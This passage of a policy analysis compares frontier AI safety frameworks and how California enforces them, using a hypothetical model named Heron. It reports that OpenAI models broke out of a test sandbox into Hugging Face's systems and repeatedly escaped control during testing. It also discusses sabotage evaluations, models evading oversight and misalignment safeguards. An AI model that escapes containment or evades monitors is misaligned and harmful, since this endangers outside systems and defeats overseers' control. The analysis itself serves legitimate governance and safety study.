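However, a company can also take such a promise back. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no law or proposal at the time required a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. It says that each of the three leading developers had walked back or worked around its own commitments over two years, and that no outside standard had prevented this. The group campaigns for regulation, and companies would dispute "worked around". Its claim about the law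 is too broad, since Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers to mitigate systemic risks, but it is right about SB 53. Under that law, a developer that lowers its standard only has to publish the new text and a reason, and California has no power to reject the reason.

One remedy is to let companies write their own frameworks but require the published versions to meet minimum standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) proposed in an August blueprint that the federal government do this for every covered developer. The group also claims that the Trump administration was already regularly preventing model releases on unspecified criteria. If so, developers would benefit from a written minimum too, because they would at least know in advance what the government wanted.

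*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a federal proposal from November, would take the job of setting standards away from the companies. The document names no author or sponsor, and its authorship is not publicly known. It is separate from the plan that Senator Maria Cantwell released on 7 October, which would have NIST write risk-based standards and require independent audits before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

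Under the November proposal, NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would set hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires. They would publish the levels within six months and test them against real incidents. Federal examiners would then work inside the leading developers, with full access to models and facilities, to check that the safeguards matched the risk. AI for high-risk military and intelligence work would have to meet standards modelled on those for weapons. Companies that knowingly hid serious risks or misrepresented their systems' safety could face penalties and civil liability.

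The proposal compares its hazard levels to the government's categories for nuclear facilities and biosafety levels for laboratories. Anthropic also compared its own levels to biosafety levels in 2023, so it and the proposal agree on the method but differ over who should control it. Public control would fix the problem of Heron's vaguer rival, because both companies would face the same rule whatever they had written. Companies would also have less reason to write "may", because a firm voluntary promise would no longer be the main thing a regulator could enforce.

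Six months looks optimistic. An AI model's danger depends on what users can get it to do, which developers have struggled for three years to measure, whereas regulators can classify a nuclear facility largely by the material it holds. The proposal also gives little detail on how it would treat an ordinary commercial model. It describes penalties under the heading of defence AI, and doesn't state whether an examiner who found Heron's safeguards too weak could stop the model's release to hospitals and banks.

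It would be better to divide decisions between the government and the developer according to what each can know. The government could define severe harm, set a limit on risk, require a named person to approve each release, and set a deadline for results. The developer could choose the tests and safeguards, but would have to show an outside examiner that they met the standard. Heron's staff would still design their forty intrusions, but would no longer decide alone what the company may do after a score of twenty-nine.

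## February to April 2026: Anthropic and Google rewrite their frameworks

Once California could fine a developer for breaking its published framework, each company had to decide which of its safety promises to put in that document. Anthropic wrote a new framework to comply with the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as a voluntary policy, which it rewrote in February 2026. Google kept a single Frontier Safety Framework and revised it in April.

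### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply. The company had supported the bill in a September statement, before it became law (Anthropic, 2025).

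Anthropic said when it announced the compliance framework that the document would be used for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". It said the RSP would describe what the company thinks best practice should be, even when that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" what the law requires. The table compares the compliance framework with version 3.0 of the RSP, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

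| | Frontier Compliance Framework | RSP version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Meet legal requirements | State Anthropic's voluntary policy |
| Harm covered | For SB 53, the legal threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | "The most severe potential harms", such as existential threats |
| Dangers named | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI; loss of control | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research |
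| Who can enforce it | California's attorney general | Nobody under SB 53, if the law treats the documents as separate |
| Rule for changes | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change | Board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust; Anthropic publishes by the effective date |

The voluntary RSP is not simply a stricter version of the legal compliance framework, because its table of capability thresholds has no entry for cyberattacks. Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, is dangerous because it helps attackers break into hospitals and power grids. If Anthropic had built Heron, the compliance framework would be the more relevant document.

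Anthropic says the split is meant to keep the RSP focused on its most important measures, rather than expand it "to address every obligation we face". The split also makes it harder for California to treat a broken RSP promise as a violation of SB 53. This may have appealed to Anthropic's lawyers, but that is an inference, since the company does not give it as a reason.

Although the RSP is labeled voluntary, it is still subject to the general rules on deceiving customers and investors and to SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California could even argue that the RSP is itself a framework under the statute, which defines the term broadly as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. No court has ruled on that argument.

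### What replaced the pause pledge

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was "a public commitment not to train or deploy" a model capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

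The gap between the two is clearest for models that could significantly help a well-equipped team develop new biological weapons. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that neither use nor theft of it will make a catastrophe significantly more likely. It thinks this would probably require security at about level 4 on RAND's five-level scale. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as its existing AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) measures to more kinds of use, and to warn policymakers about the most worrying routes to a weapon.

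Suppose Anthropic built such a model and could not reach level 4. Under the old pledge, it would have had to hold the model back if its safeguards left the risk unacceptable. Under version 3.0, it could apply its ASL-3 protections, report that it fell short of its own recommendation, explain why it thought the benefits justified the risk, and go ahead.

Anthropic added two new kinds of document to make such decisions visible:

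- A **Frontier Safety Roadmap** sets goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls them public goals that it will grade itself against, not "hard commitments". It says it will "strive to avoid" lowering a goal merely because it cannot meet it.
- A **Risk Report**, due every three to six months, covers all the company's publicly deployed models and some internal ones. It must give the evidence, the safeguards, the remaining risk and the reasons for thinking that the benefits justify it.

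The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a Risk Report. If the decision to proceed depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too. Anthropic must also acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other developers' models. These rules improve on a private comparison with rivals because they give outsiders a statement to test and require approval from people other than the two executives.

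Anthropic still promises to delay work in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, roughly one that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. Anthropic will delay as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain the risk and that Anthropic's own safeguards are weaker than theirs.

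Neither situation seems likely to arise often. Anthropic would need good evidence about its rivals' unreleased models, and it admits that it will often lack such information. If three companies were close in capability and one was careless, neither promise would apply, although a commitment to pause would be most useful in that situation.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. The first was that its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but its results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

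Anthropic had already met the same problem when assessing AI research capabilities. Two weeks before the rewrite, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for fully automating entry-level AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. Despite concluding that the model was below the threshold, it published a report on the model's potential for sabotage.

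Anthropic also blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate" and said it could not by itself meet the requirements for more advanced models. RAND describes its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable states, as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to reach, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

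Ambiguity in the tests is a reason to improve them or to act early, and Anthropic says it had been acting early by applying safeguards whenever it was unsure. But ambiguity does not by itself justify giving up a promise to stop. The security problem is a better reason, because a company that cannot reach a required level of security would have to stop indefinitely. Still, a promise to pause is meant for that case, and readers of the 2023 policy could reasonably have expected Anthropic to accept that outcome.

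In the policy itself, Anthropic mainly argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". Changing the promise early had the advantage that Anthropic wasn't rewriting a rule days before a launch, as it had in May 2025, but it also means nobody will find out whether Anthropic would have kept the original pledge.

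The AI Now Institute and reviewers for the Future of Life Institute read the change as a retreat. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) was more sympathetic. GovAI's researchers say in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow. They value the roadmap and Risk Reports for their transparency, but note that both still rely largely on self-reporting. They also worry that other developers will use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

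GovAI's point about honesty is strong if Anthropic would have broken the pledge. But a broken pledge would at least have been obvious to staff, journalists and investors, whereas under version 3.0 the same decision to continue could comply with the policy.

### Four more versions by July

Anthropic revised the policy four more times in under five months, ending with version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July. It numbered the revisions as minor updates, but some changed who could check its decisions.

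| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clarified the threshold for automated AI research and said that Anthropic might pause even when the policy didn't require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May | Redefined the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Revised the AI research threshold again and limited who inside the company must see unredacted Risk Reports |

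Anthropic now writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases outside its two delay commitments. Staff can quote this in an internal argument, but it doesn't oblige the company to do anything. Anthropic said that the April edit didn't significantly change the policy's substance.

The AI research threshold shows how hard it is to define a danger that has not happened before. In version 3.0, a model would cross it if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. These are different because doubling research effort doesn't necessarily double progress. Anthropic chose the first meaning. In its example, if computing power and efficiency together normally improve ninefold in a year, doubling the rate means an 81-fold improvement in a year, which would normally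 take two.

In July Anthropic added that a model doesn't cross the threshold if AI tools merely keep progress steady. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut progress to a third of its usual rate, but AI tools brought it back to normal. The tools would have tripled the rate of progress, yet this would not count as dramatic acceleration. Anthropic reasons that progress would then probably continue on trend instead of accelerating uncontrollably. A model could still cross the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost.

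The reasoning is sensible for a threshold meant to detect runaway improvement. But the same definition also determines when Anthropic's two delay commitments apply and when a heavily redacted Risk Report must have an outside review, so a narrower definition postpones those checks too.

Anthropic also used to promise unredacted reports to all staff with ordinary clearance. It now promises them to at least 200 employees, and a lightly redacted version to the rest. It says it needs to restrict very sensitive information as the company grows. That is a normal security practice, but it means fewer employees will be able to notice if the public version omits something important.

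### What Google changed

Google published version 3.1 on 17 April 2026, the first edition without a press release, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a GovAI researcher. It was still the newest edition Google DeepMind listed on 23 September, Rijo (2026) reports in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*.

The main addition is the Tracked Capability Level (TCL), which is set below the Critical Capability Level (CCL). A model that reaches a TCL already has a dangerous ability, though a less severe one, whereas a model that reaches an alert threshold has come close to a CCL.

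Google DeepMind defines two TCLs. One covers models that give attackers with low to medium resources enough help to create a material risk of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack causing significant harm. Google doesn't explain how "significant" harm differs from "severe" harm, so a reader can't tell which level applies to a model that might help poison a hundred people.

The other TCL concerns models that understand their situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out" that they would significantly undermine human control. The GovAI reviewer calls this definition vague and asks which tests Google would use. The criticism is fair, but the wording usefully lets Google act without first proving that a model is dangerous. Doubt is enough to trigger periodic assessments that include high-risk uses inside the company.

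Google also raised the security it recommends for models at the misuse CCLs from RAND's level 2 to a new "Security Level 2+", which is meant to protect against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Google's examples include background checks, dedicated insider-threat teams, and round-the-clock monitoring for intruders. Anthropic, by contrast, had narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025 so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

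Google explains why it didn't choose stronger security for cyber models. It accepts that well-resourced states might want to steal such a model, but it expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the damage, and it judges that stronger security would hold back innovation too much. One can dispute that judgement, especially for hospitals that take years to replace old software, but Google has at least stated the trade-off.

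Google will review at least once a year whether the framework is still appropriate and whether the company has followed it. It will do this sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that the framework's appropriateness or the company's compliance has been "materially undermined". Google does not promise to publish the findings. Anthropic's RSP provides for a third party to check roughly once a year whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were safe.

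Google's change log lists the new tiers, the security level, a merged section on AI research and misalignment, more detail on risk management, the governance paragraph and the glossary. It leaves out several smaller edits that affect Google's obligations, such as the weaker promise about yearly updates. It gives no reasons for the changes apart from a few words on why Google raised security. SB 53 requires a published justification for a material change, and Google has given little justification if the change log is its only explanation.

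### Wording that matches the law

Several parts of version 3.1 closely resemble requirements in SB 53 or the European code of practice.

| Google's version 3.1 | Closest legal text |
|---|---|
| Decides whether a later version of a model involves a "substantial modification" | SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a substantially modified model, and a framework that explains how the developer identifies one |
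| Describes internal governance meant to ensure "robust implementation" | SB 53 requires a framework to describe governance practices that ensure implementation |
| Allocates responsibility "across all levels of the organization" | The European code requires clear responsibility for systemic risk at all levels |
| Adds protection against insiders | SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer secures unreleased weights against internal and external parties |
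| Reviews adequacy and adherence yearly, or sooner if there is reason for concern | The European code requires a similar assessment with almost the same trigger |

Version 3.1 also uses the headings "risk identification" and "risk acceptance determination". Both appear in an example framework that METR based mainly on the European code.

It is reasonable to infer that Google revised the text partly to meet these laws, since it had signed the code and SB 53 had been in force for more than three months. But Google does not say so, and its only reference to SB 53 is a footnote link to Anthropic's announcement. Legislators and the drafters of the European code also borrowed from the companies' earlier frameworks, so influence ran both ways. The governance row is the best evidence of legal influence because Google added a section that mostly just states, in terms close to the law's, that governance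 exists.

### Taking Heron through version 3.1

Suppose Google had built Heron, which completed 29 of 40 practice intrusions. Its testers thought that completing about 30 would mean it had reached the cyber Critical Capability Level (CCL).

Heron is a new frontier model, so a public launch would require the full tests. A footnote in Google DeepMind's framework exempts low-risk releases. The glossary describes these as small, private and restricted to particular groups, but Google sets no maximum number of users.

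To use the exception, the unnamed governance function must find that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a threshold, "including with a safety case where a CCL has been reached". This could mean that Google must write a safety case for Heron on the assumption that it has reached the CCL. It could also mean that Google needs a safety case only if it already knows that Heron has reached the CCL, and could therefore give an untested Heron to trusted testers without one. The first reading offers more protection, but the second fits the words "has been reached" more easily.

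Google measures Heron's inherent risk, the danger it would pose without safeguards, mainly through "early warning evaluations" like the forty intrusions, with help from experts where needed. Google says it will "seek to apply appropriate" tools and computing power, so that Heron performs in the tests roughly as it would for a determined attacker. Google decides what is appropriate, and must also judge whether the resulting harm would be "severe".

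This step matters more for cyber models than for biological ones. If Google finds that a model has reached no TCL or CCL, its risk counts as acceptable under the framework. A model that falls just short of the biological CCL could still reach the TCL below it and need a review of its residual risk, but there is no cyber TCL. If Google decided that twenty-nine was not quite enough, the framework would still require a response plan because Heron had crossed its alert threshold, but not a safety case or the governance function's approval before release.

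**Securing the weights.** If Google concludes that Heron has reached the CCL, it needs to protect the weights as a condition of both further development and release. The standard is Security Level 2+, "or we otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate". The evidence would include penetration tests, in which staff or contractors try to break in.

Google gives examples of what could justify a lower level. It could show that its security matches what others apply to similar models. If a rival kept an equally capable model at level 2, Google could cite that to justify doing the same. It could also decide that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. It would still have to find the deployment risk acceptable, which would be hard for Heron because users could remove its safeguards. The framework does not say whether development must stop if Google can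 satisfy none of these alternatives.

Google then builds safeguards and tests them to measure the residual risk. Heron's red team made five hundred attempts, and two got past both the refusals and the monitor. Google says its assessment "could" consider such results, along with the size of the release, the weaknesses of rival models and the history of similar misuse. Google does not set a maximum number of successful attacks.

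Google says that safeguards could be weaker if data suggested that attempted misuse was unlikely. This historical evidence needs particular care for the first model with a new ability, because a short record of attacks would mostly show that criminals had not yet had the chance. Google also says that safeguards should be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation", so the downsides of a delay can influence how much risk it accepts.

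**Making the safety case.** Because Heron has reached a CCL, Google must write a safety case. A model at a TCL needs only the residual risk assessment. Google lists considerations it may base the safety case on, but doesn't require an outside expert to read the case.

**Approving the release.** The governance function must find the residual risk acceptable before Heron goes to outside users. Google must hold this review, but it decides what counts as acceptable and admits that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

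After release, Google may update the safety case if monitoring or incidents reveal something new. It must submit any material update for review. A manager could therefore avoid a second review by deciding that a new kind of attack didn't justify changing the safety case.

A few months later, Google improves Heron's ability to work through long tasks. It must test the new version in full only if performance has materially increased and Google believes that the increase could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. Staff can consult general benchmarks and may run a few automated danger tests. This saves them from repeating weeks of work after every small change. Version 3.1 of the framework sensibly specifies a comparison with the last version of Heron that Google fully tested, because otherwise a series of modest updates could each pass as minor.

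**Telling the government.** Google aims to tell governments about an unmitigated public danger, including details such as test results and planned safeguards. This clause would probably never apply to Heron, because Google would have found its residual risk acceptable before release. Version 3.1 does not promise to publish the test results either, but SB 53 fills that gap by requiring a public report when Google deploys the model.

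### One document or two

OpenAI also has a separate compliance document, so only Google, of the three earliest publishers, appears to rely on a single document. The GovAI reviewer tentatively welcomes Google's choice and considers the separation at Anthropic and OpenAI unnecessary.

A single framework gives staff one standard to learn and outsiders one text to compare with the company's conduct. If a company has two, someone has to decide which one applies when a release is disputed. Suppose Anthropic's compliance framework allowed Heron's launch, but staff working on the next Risk Report thought the danger was unjustified. A manager under pressure to launch could cite the compliance framework, because violating it can bring a fine, and treat the other framework as advice.

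A single document also makes it harder to dismiss a dropped commitment as a change of voluntary policy. If Anthropic had put its old pause pledge in an SB 53 framework, the company could still have removed the pledge, but the law would have required it to justify the change publicly and made it liable for any breach before then. When Anthropic published its compliance framework in December 2025, it praised SB 53 because the law "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later". Anthropic was writing about transparency practices, and it announced the February rewrite openly. But SB 53 protects only the commitments that a company puts in its SB 53 framework.

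The case for two documents is that a company can promise more in one where a mistake won't lead to a $1 million fine. Anthropic's voluntary policy partly supports this. It names the officials who approve decisions, sets a schedule for Risk Reports, and bars contracts that could discourage employees from raising safety concerns in public. Google's framework contains nothing as specific on any of these points. A lawyer at Google could reasonably object to adding a fixed reporting schedule, since a missed deadline might become a violation.

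Two companies are too few to show that the number of documents caused the difference. Anthropic's policy was more specific than Google's long before SB 53 existed. After the law took effect, Google added a new tier and a stronger security level to its single document, though it worded the security level as a recommendation. The threat of a fine therefore did not stop Google from raising its standards.

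The legal advantage of a single document is also smaller than it looks. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so California has to rely on the press, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions. Anthropic's annual outside review may therefore be a better procedural check on its voluntary promises than anything SB 53 provides for its enforceable ones.

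Having two documents is defensible if readers can tell which promises are in both. Anthropic could publish a list of the RSP's main commitments, marking the ones it repeats in its compliance framework and stating which text prevails in a conflict. Without that list, a customer or investor who reads only the RSP, the more ambitious of the two, may assume that all of it is legally enforceable. Google has less to explain because it has a single standard, but that standard would be more useful if it contained more firm promises about matters the company controls, such as who approves a release and when the company publishes the results.

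## 2026: disputes over whether companies kept to their frameworks

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in the first week of February 2026, five weeks after California's SB 53 took effect. Within days the Midas Project, the watchdog group that had tracked the Seoul commitments, claimed that OpenAI had launched the model without a safeguard its own Preparedness Framework required. If so, OpenAI had also broken SB 53. Nolan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the case might become the law's first test. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied.

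### The GPT-5.3-Codex clause

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework sets several requirements for models with that rating, including "safeguards against misalignment" before large-scale internal deployment. These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do.

The Midas Project argued that GPT-5.3-Codex needed the safeguards because OpenAI had treated it as High. The framework's description of the risk, beside the safeguards in the same table, mentions long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI argued that the safeguards therefore applied only to a model that was High and also had long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex did not have that autonomy.

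OpenAI admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had explained its meaning in the safety report published with the model, where it wrote that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. But in the introduction to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it was treating the model as High and "activating the associated safeguards", so anyone who stopped reading there would have assumed that it had activated all of them. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an account of the Midas Project's findings, OpenAI acknowledged only on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

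The Midas Project's reading fits the text better. An explanation of why something is dangerous doesn't normally limit the precautions that accompany it, and a drafter who wanted an exception would put it with the rule. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, reached the same conclusion. OpenAI's reading is easier to defend as policy, since a model that loses track of its task after an hour has less opportunity to sabotage anything.

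OpenAI's reading still required showing that the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

Some of OpenAI's own results, however, suggested greater autonomy. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 80 percent of the scenarios in practice attacks on simulated networks, against 53 percent for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that this suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, scored the model's ability to sabotage AI research at 0.88 out of 1, up from 0.66 for the predecessor, and warned that such gains might weaken safety arguments that rely on a model being unable to do harm. These results do not prove that the model had reached long-range autonomy. Apollo had set it short tasks and told it to commit sabotage,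 and found that it rarely deceived anyone covertly.

OpenAI also treated uncertainty about cybersecurity and autonomy in opposite ways. It had no definitive evidence that the model was High for cybersecurity, but treated it as High because it couldn't rule that out. For autonomy, it took the lack of a demonstration as a reason not to apply the safeguards. If it had applied the "cannot rule out" standard to both, the model would probably have needed the safeguards under either reading of the clause.

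The clause concerns large-scale internal use, so the public launch may not be the relevant date. Such use could have begun weeks earlier, and outsiders don't know when OpenAI's engineers started relying on the model.

### Wording that would have settled it

A few more words would have prevented the dispute. Suppose a model called Heron has High cyber capability and its developer's tests for long-range autonomy are inconclusive. These invented clauses would lead to different answers in this case.

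| Clause | Does Heron need misalignment safeguards? |
|---|---|
| "Models with High cyber capability, and models with long-range autonomy, require misalignment safeguards." | Yes, because either ability is enough |
| "Models with High cyber capability and long-range autonomy require misalignment safeguards." | Only if it has both, which nobody knows |
| The second clause, plus: "We treat a model as having long-range autonomy unless our tests rule it out." | Yes, because the tests are inconclusive |
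| The second clause, plus: "A model has long-range autonomy if it completes half of our week-long tasks." | The score decides |

The first two clauses differ by a pair of commas and a repeated "models with". The third and fourth define the disputed term. Under the third, uncertainty counts in favour of caution. The fourth gives outsiders a number to ask for, although a company could choose tasks that are too hard.

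A developer can't foresee every ambiguity, so it could also add a general rule that the stricter reading applies until it publishes an amendment. Similarly, courts often read an unclear contract term against the party that wrote it. Whether a court would read a framework under SB 53 that way is unknown.

The Midas Project also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. OpenAI explained its reading in the document that accompanied the launch, too late for outsiders to object beforehand. SB 53's requirement to justify material changes may not prevent this, because a company can argue that new wording only clarifies its framework and changes nothing.

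California's attorney general would not say whether his office was investigating. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

### Whether the July attack crossed the Critical threshold

In July, two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, broke out of a closed test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 as High for cybersecurity, but several outside experts said the attack appeared to meet the framework's definition of Critical (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified suitable safeguards and security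 controls.

A model reaches the Critical cyber threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

| Part of the definition | What outsiders knew in late July |
|---|---|
| Exploits unknown flaws without human help | The models had done this |
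| Flaws of all severity levels | Unclear |
| Many well-defended systems | Doubtful, since the public accounts concerned OpenAI's test environment and one company |
| *Or:* a new attack strategy, from a general goal | Plausible, since the models had acted independently for days |
| A well-defended target | Arguable, since the definition sets no standard of defence |

Johnston thought a plain reading would put the models at Critical, but acknowledged that the flaws they used might not have been severe enough. That doubt affects only the first route to Critical, and the second fits the attack better. Under the second route, a company could still dispute whether the strategy was new or the target was well defended. One incident is also weak evidence that a model could attack "many" systems. Still, a real attack on another company was better evidence than the practice exercises developers normally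 rely on.

OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about whether the models were Critical. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee. The review was a reasonable way to investigate the cause, but the framework's requirement to halt doesn't depend on finding it. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that if the attack didn't cross the threshold, OpenAI needed to say much more about how the threshold worked.

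The attack also revived the February dispute. Johnston pointed out that the models had shown long-range autonomy, and asked where the misalignment safeguards were. OpenAI could no longer easily argue that the autonomy condition was unmet, though it might have argued that a test is not a large-scale internal deployment. On that reading, the framework would have required less protection for a dangerous test than for routine internal use.

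OpenAI wrote its Preparedness Framework voluntarily, but SB 53 can make promises in such a framework binding, so Nolan's July article is incomplete when it describes the framework as voluntary. Because OpenAI also has a separate compliance document, California might have to show that the law covers a promise in the Preparedness Framework before enforcing it.

### OpenAI releases a model it rated Critical

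In August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. Under the approach it had taken to GPT-5.3-Codex, that would have been enough to treat the model as Critical and halt development. OpenAI did announce a two-week pause in training aimed at deployment, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, it named Astra its first model at the Critical cyber level. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, reserving the full cyber abilities for a small group of testers.

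The release didn't necessarily break the framework. The clause requires OpenAI to stop work only until it has specified its standards for a Critical model, and it doesn't forbid further training or a sale after that. Whether OpenAI complied depends on whether it finished those standards before it resumed work. The clause doesn't support reading "Critical" as "too dangerous to sell", though a reader in 2025 might have understood it that way.

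### California's suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. His office was also monitoring whether the wider industry complied with state law, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

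The caption of the complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. It also cites a section of the Civil Code that lets public officials act against a public nuisance, roughly an unreasonable interference with the rights or safety of a whole community. The caption does not cite SB 53, so it does not by itself justify calling the suit an SB 53 case. SB 53 could still support the case, because a plaintiff can use the Unfair Competition Law to sue over a breach of another statute.

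The California Attorney General makes several allegations, which no court has yet tested:

- OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without enough safeguards or monitoring.
- It assured the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, which was misleading.
- It ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later.
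- It "failed to comply with its own internal policies".
- It withheld information about other incidents from investigators.

The state also says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications.

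Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He is also seeking civil penalties, which the Unfair Competition Law caps at $2,500 per violation. If each incident counted as one violation, 80 incidents would cost OpenAI at most $200,000, though a court could instead count misleading statements, as one did in the pelvic mesh case. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change its practices could matter more than the penalties.

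OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit seemed to target OpenAI for a problem that all the major AI labs had found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general. If other developers have similar trouble, that may help OpenAI argue that its precautions were reasonable by industry standards. It would help less against the deception claim, which depends on what OpenAI told people.

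The older laws give the state some advantages over SB 53. Under SB 53, the state would have to identify a promise in OpenAI's framework and show that the company broke it, which could reopen the arguments about "large-scale" and "all severity levels". For the deception claim, the state can use assurances OpenAI made anywhere, including in blog posts, so careful drafting of the framework offers little protection if the company makes firmer claims elsewhere. For the nuisance claim, the state can argue that the testing was dangerous regardless of what OpenAI had promised.

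The nuisance claim has its own difficulty, because the attack hit one company and the state is largely suing over a risk to everyone else. Bonta's office describes the harm partly as a cost that others now bear. The summary of the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) says that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". A business can be liable for a hazard it helped to spread. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. But lead paint was already in people's houses, whereas much of the danger from future escapes is only predicted.

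California also objects that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards while it trains and tests models. One legitimate reason to do this is that a model that refuses dangerous requests can look less capable than it is. But testers then depend on the closed environment and the people watching it to prevent harm. A framework focused on release safeguards can miss a danger that is greatest before release, when the model has the fewest restrictions.

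The allegation about internal policies comes closest to a claim that OpenAI broke its framework. In the complaint's introduction, the state doesn't say which policies it means. They could include the Preparedness Framework or rules that OpenAI never published. Breaking unpublished rules would matter mainly as evidence that OpenAI knew what care required and that its public assurances were untrue.

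### Google and xAI in the Midas Project's record

The Midas Project, which itself accuses AI companies of violations, keeps a public record of changes to their safety policies and alleged violations of them. Gallagher uses this record to accuse Google and xAI of breaking their rules and Anthropic of weakening its own. The figures and company replies below come from Gallagher's account.

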